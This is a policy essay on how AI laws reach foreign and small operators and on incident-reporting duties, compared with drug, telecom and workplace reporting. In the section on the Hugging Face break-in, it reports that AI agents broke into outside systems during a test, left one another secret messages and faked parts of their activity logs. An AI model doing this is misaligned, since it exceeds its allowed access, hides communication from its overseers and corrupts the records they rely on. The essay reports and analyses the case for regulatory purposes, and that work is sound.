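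European laws try to avoid this by requiring many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the Union. Under the AI Act, foreign suppliers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models need one. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers officials' questions. If it believes the supplier is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the authorities. Suppliers of free open-weight models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. A foreign operator that only uses someone else's system doesn't need a representative, so a Canadian pharmacy with European customers could run its chatbot without one.

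Officials can contact a company's representative, but they can't necessarily fine it. An English court decided in 2021 that people couldn't sue a company's privacy representative for the company's own violations. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets authorities hold the representative liable. A liable representative will want to know its client well and may ask for a deposit, much like an insurer that issues a bond. Liability therefore makes the duty to appoint a representative more effective, but also more expensive for a small company.

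A company that ignores the law also won't bother to appoint a representative. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a foreign website that published people's addresses, €525,000 for not having one. The authority then had to collect the fine from a company it couldn't reach.

The FCC avoids the problem by regulating the American companies that deal with foreign ones. It doesn't claim direct authority over foreign phone companies, but it bars American companies from accepting calls with American numbers from any foreign company that isn't in the database. In April 2026 it proposed to fine an American company, Voxbeam, for carrying calls from an unlisted foreign company. Some foreign companies seem to have responded by renting a server or a shared address in the United States and presenting themselves as American. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also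 voted in November to bar several Chinese companies from direct access to American phone numbers.

Governments can use app stores in the same way. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used people's data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company could still run them without DeepSeek's involvement. Blocking foreign websites would go further, but officials could also use that power against news and political opponents.

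A duty to appoint a representative works best on companies that want to stay in a market and have something to lose there. For a small operator, it adds a fixed cost for each representative, and the total grows with the number of countries that impose the duty. If a representative charged €2,000 a year, the firm with the tenants' letter service could cover the whole European Union for that price. If thirty other countries passed similar laws, the firm would owe another €60,000 a year and would probably stop serving most of them.

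## Do incident reports work when the reporters are many and small?

A regulator that can run 100 investigations a year could choose them better if operators told it what had gone wrong. But a pharmacy that reports its chatbot's mistake gives evidence against itself to the regulator and perhaps to the victim's lawyer. A small firm may also not know that it has to report, or may never notice the mistake.

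### Seven choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- whether its purpose is to learn from accidents or to hold someone responsible
- who sends reports and who receives them
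- whether it covers safety, people's rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come, from a mere flaw to a near miss to an injury
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the lesson, auditing the firm or punishing it.

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or punishment affects most of its other design choices. Few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. American aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing what it learns. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied this system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more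 willing to join, because developers compete hard and guard information about their models.

The choice of reporter matters because no single firm has all the information. In the overdose case, the parent knows about the harm, the pharmacy or its host has the conversation, and Meta may know nothing. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. So the parent would probably complain to the pharmacy, and a law that required only Meta to report would depend on the pharmacy passing the complaint on.

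A system that covers only serious harm also misses most of what could be learned. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. If chatbot incidents follow a similar pattern, a regulator that receives reports only of major harm learns of fewer than one incident in 100.

### Who has to report AI incidents

| | Who must report | Usual deadline | Starts |
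|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU, largest models | Developers | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Suppliers, with help from operators | 15 days | December 2027 |
| Moran's federal bill | Developers that officials designate | 7 days | Not law |

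The three state laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report. A start-up with one such model and no sales must therefore report incidents but can't be fined if it doesn't. New York and Illinois share California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. Illinois requires each report to go to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general.

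The states also share a definition. A "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

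Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dose that kills a child. The pharmacy doesn't have to report the death because it didn't train the model. Even if Llama were above the threshold, Meta probably wouldn't have to report it either, because a wrong answer is hard to describe as a loss of control. The state could therefore learn about the death only from someone with no duty to report it.

The EU's AI Act does require operators to report. An operator that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the supplier, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The supplier normally has 15 days to report, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. If the operator can't reach the supplier, it must file the report itself. But the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for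 AI in regulated products, so for now these duties cover almost nothing. The pharmacy's chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk uses. If it counts as a medical device, its maker must report serious incidents under the EU's separate medical device rules.

The act's reporting duty for the largest models has applied since August 2025 and covers only developers. It sets no fixed deadline, but the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

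Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has proposed a broader federal reporting duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, based on their abilities or other thresholds. Developers would have to report attempts by a model to escape oversight, thefts of its parameters, and newly discovered abilities to help with cyberattacks or weapons. They would also have to report near misses where only luck or an outsider prevented the harm. The bill has been introduced as H.R. 9477, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

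Moran's bill could reach some small firms, because a firm that retrains a covered model counts as a developer if the change makes the model meet the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can cost less than 20 cents, so a tiny operator could in principle qualify. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per day of violation, so a report one week late could cost up to $14 million. Officials would have to consider the firm's culpability and good faith, but the bill doesn't mention the firm's size.

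### One break-in under each law

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the incident may not have required a report. Three of the four reporting categories require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur, such as death or injury, and the fourth covers deception. The exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. But it was unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available, and it was even harder to show a materially higher risk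 of catastrophe.

Evidence of deception emerged more than two weeks after Snow spoke, when METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If a developer owes a report only after it has established deception, it may never have to look for it. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to uncover such facts.

To compare the deadlines, suppose that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI may well have known earlier.

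| | Duty to report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to the state | 31 July |
| New York and Illinois, if in force | Doubtful, under the same definition | 19 July |
| EU, largest models | Possibly | 21 July |
| EU, high-risk systems | No | None |
| Moran's bill | Probably, if officials had designated the models | 23 July |

The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. But the break-in may not have done enough damage to count as a "serious incident" under the act, and the duty may not have covered a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Moran's bill fits better because it lists unauthorised access to systems and requires no injury. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but only if officials can learn nothing from that behaviour about what the model might do in ordinary use.

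OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days before the California deadline in this example. A California report only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. So even if the law had applied, the state might have learned less from the report than from OpenAI's announcement.

The first account was also incomplete. A Reuters article of 28 July, listed in the AI Incident Database, reported that a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, had been compromised. The state laws let developers amend a report when they learn more, while Moran's bill would require them to. Wei and Heim favour a quick first notice followed by details, because investigating a complex system takes time.

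A company that discloses voluntarily can also choose what outsiders examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

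OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would set a 72-hour deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

### What developers have filed

Nobody outside government seems to know how many reports California has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel that developers use, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

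California must publish anonymised totals of reported incidents every year from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". California's law covers so few developers and defines an incident so narrowly that the total could be zero even if every developer complied.

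Older reporting systems therefore offer better evidence about whether the duty works.

### Makers must report side effects and doctors may

An American drug maker must tell the FDA within 15 days when it learns of a side effect that is serious and not on the drug's label. It reports milder or expected ones in periodic batches. Doctors and patients can report to the maker or the FDA but mostly don't have to, apart from certain reactions to vaccines.

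Most drug side effects are never reported to officials. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that in the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where about 80 percent were missed, but not in hospitals.

Drug makers comply more often once they know of a reaction. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million reports of serious, unexpected reactions and found that makers had sent roughly 10 percent of them late. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late. But the study couldn't count reports that makers never sent. Makers can also report only the reactions they hear about, so their compulsory reports depend on doctors and patients who volunteer information. An AI law that covers only developers has the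 same weakness.

The reports have still been useful. Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) identified 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects between 1953 and 2013. For 72 percent of them, the evidence was reports about individual patients. A few reports can be enough when the harm is unusual and someone collects them in one place. But they can't show how common a side effect is, because officials don't know how many cases go unreported.

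Suppose a flaw in a shared model leads 500 pharmacy chatbots to give one dangerous answer each. If pharmacies report as often as doctors do, the regulator gets about 30 reports, enough to notice a pattern. If the flaw affects only 20 pharmacies, the regulator gets about one report, which looks like an isolated mistake.

American drug law also spares small companies some work. A company that only packs or distributes a drug can send the complaints it receives to the drug's approved maker within five days, and the maker reports to the FDA. Similarly, the pharmacy could send its complaint to the host, which knows which version of the model it was running and whether it had compressed that model.

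### Outages measured in user-minutes

American phone companies must report outages to the FCC. The usual threshold is 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes.

| Users affected | Outage that must be reported |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3 hours |
| 500 | 30 hours |

Traditional phone companies must send a first notice within two hours, an initial report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days. Outages that affect emergency calls have their own thresholds.

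This rule is lenient toward small companies because the outages they cause are usually small, but it doesn't exempt them. California's exemption from fines instead depends on a developer's revenue, regardless of how much harm its model does. An AI rule modeled on the outage rule could count the people who received a dangerous answer. It would need a separate trigger for deaths and serious injuries, because a fatal dose is worth reporting even if it affects only one customer.

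Measuring harm separately at each company can miss a shared cause, though. Suppose a host fails for two hours and takes down 1,000 operators with 500 users each. Each operator loses 60,000 user-minutes, far below the FCC's threshold, but together they lose 60 million, almost 67 times the threshold. Nobody has to report the outage unless the law also counts it at the host.

In April 2014, a software fault at one contractor's centre in Colorado similarly prevented more than 6,600 emergency calls from getting through across seven states for up to six hours. The FCC found that inadequate alarms had delayed the discovery of the cause, and three companies later agreed to pay about $21 million between them. Operators that share a model are in much the same position as the dozens of local call centres affected, none of which could see the whole problem.

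### Do small firms report less?

Workplace accidents offer some direct evidence. Since 2015, American employers of almost any size have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours if an accident at work puts an employee in hospital or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye. David Michaels, who ran the agency, wrote in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) that it received 10,388 reports in the first year, perhaps half or fewer of the number it should have received. Large employers were more likely to report, and Michaels thought many small and medium-sized ones didn't know about the rule.

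Operators who don't know they have to report are easier to deal with than operators who hide incidents. A host could put the reporting form on the page where the pharmacy manages its chatbot, and remind the pharmacy of the deadline. The host might prefer to hide a complaint about its own service, so the pharmacy should also be able to report directly to officials. The three state laws already let members of the public report incidents. But officials must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so a parent's report could go unread.

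OSHA also handled most reports without sending an inspector. It asked the employer to investigate the accident and explain how it would prevent another. An AI regulator could do this with thousands of operators and keep its 100 investigations for those that gave implausible answers or had repeated failures.

It is harder to measure whether reporting makes anyone safer. Wei and Heim cite research by Aniket Kesari on state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to tell the state's attorney general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also stolen the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. The comparison suggests that reporting can make firms more careful, and that firms pay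 close attention to which breaches the law covers.

### What a report costs

In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed requiring about 316,000 organisations to report serious cyber incidents. It estimated that they would file roughly 210,000 reports over 11 years, costing industry $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. That comes to about $6,700 per report for industry, including the cost of reading the rules and keeping records, and $5,700 for the government.

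If 10,000 AI operators each reported one near miss a year, supervising them would cost $57 million a year at the government's rate. A regulator with 100 investigators also could not read every report closely. Operators would need to report near misses on a short form that software could sort, with staff reading only the clusters and the most serious cases.

Duplicate reporting duties add to the burden. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. They cite the Coast Guard's National Response Center as a better arrangement. It takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each to the right agency. AI operators could likewise send one form to one office, which would forward the pharmacy's report to the health regulator and a lender's to the bank regulator.

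The state laws let each state accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own reporting duty, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

### Lawsuits and trivial reports

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warns that reports could lead to lawsuits and that broad reporting requirements would produce useless information. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes a reply from Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents. She argues that a company that reports incidents and fixes their causes has evidence that it acted reasonably. But if a company reports an incident and doesn't fix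 the cause, the report shows that it knew about the problem.

Legal protection is a stronger reply. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. Moran's bill would keep a report out of any lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it. Victims could still sue using other evidence, such as their own copy of a conversation.

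The same bill forbids any government to use the reported information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or prevent a danger. This may go too far, because officials who learned of a reckless test from a report would need independent evidence to punish anyone, and the developer might be the only one that had any.

Aviation's protection is narrower. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days and hadn't acted deliberately. Accidents and crimes aren't protected. An AI law could likewise waive fines for an operator that promptly reports a near miss, while keeping it fully liable for any harm. The pharmacy would then have a reason to report a dangerous answer that a pharmacist caught in time.

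Thierer would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific abilities. Jeanmarie's fairly similar proposal would require reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats from weapons, but make reports of near misses voluntary. Too narrow a definition of an incident leaves out events like the break-in at Hugging Face, while a vague one leads to both trivial reports and evasion. When American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects, some denied that their defects concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for a defect it had denied was a safety problem. Large fines lead firms to report too much instead, as with the banks that file millions of suspicious activity reports.

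Arnold and Llerena suggest asking developers for less information about more incidents. Developers could report most incidents in periodic batches and send an immediate notice only when officials might need to act. They would write longer disclosures only for a narrower set of serious incidents.

### Who gets to read the reports

Secrecy encourages firms to report incidents but can stop others from learning from them. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics and employees of rival companies helped the public understand the Hugging Face break-in because they could discuss it openly. Arnold and Llerena want officials to share reports with other governments, warn companies that have the same weakness, and publish what they safely can. California's annual summary may offer little useful detail, since it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. With only a handful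 of developers, almost any such detail could also reveal which one had the incident.

Anonymity is easier to preserve among thousands of operators. If a regulator announced that one of 10,000 pharmacies had found a chatbot tripling children's doses, few people could guess which pharmacy it was. The announcement could still name the model version and the type of question, so every other pharmacy using that version could switch off dosing advice the same day.
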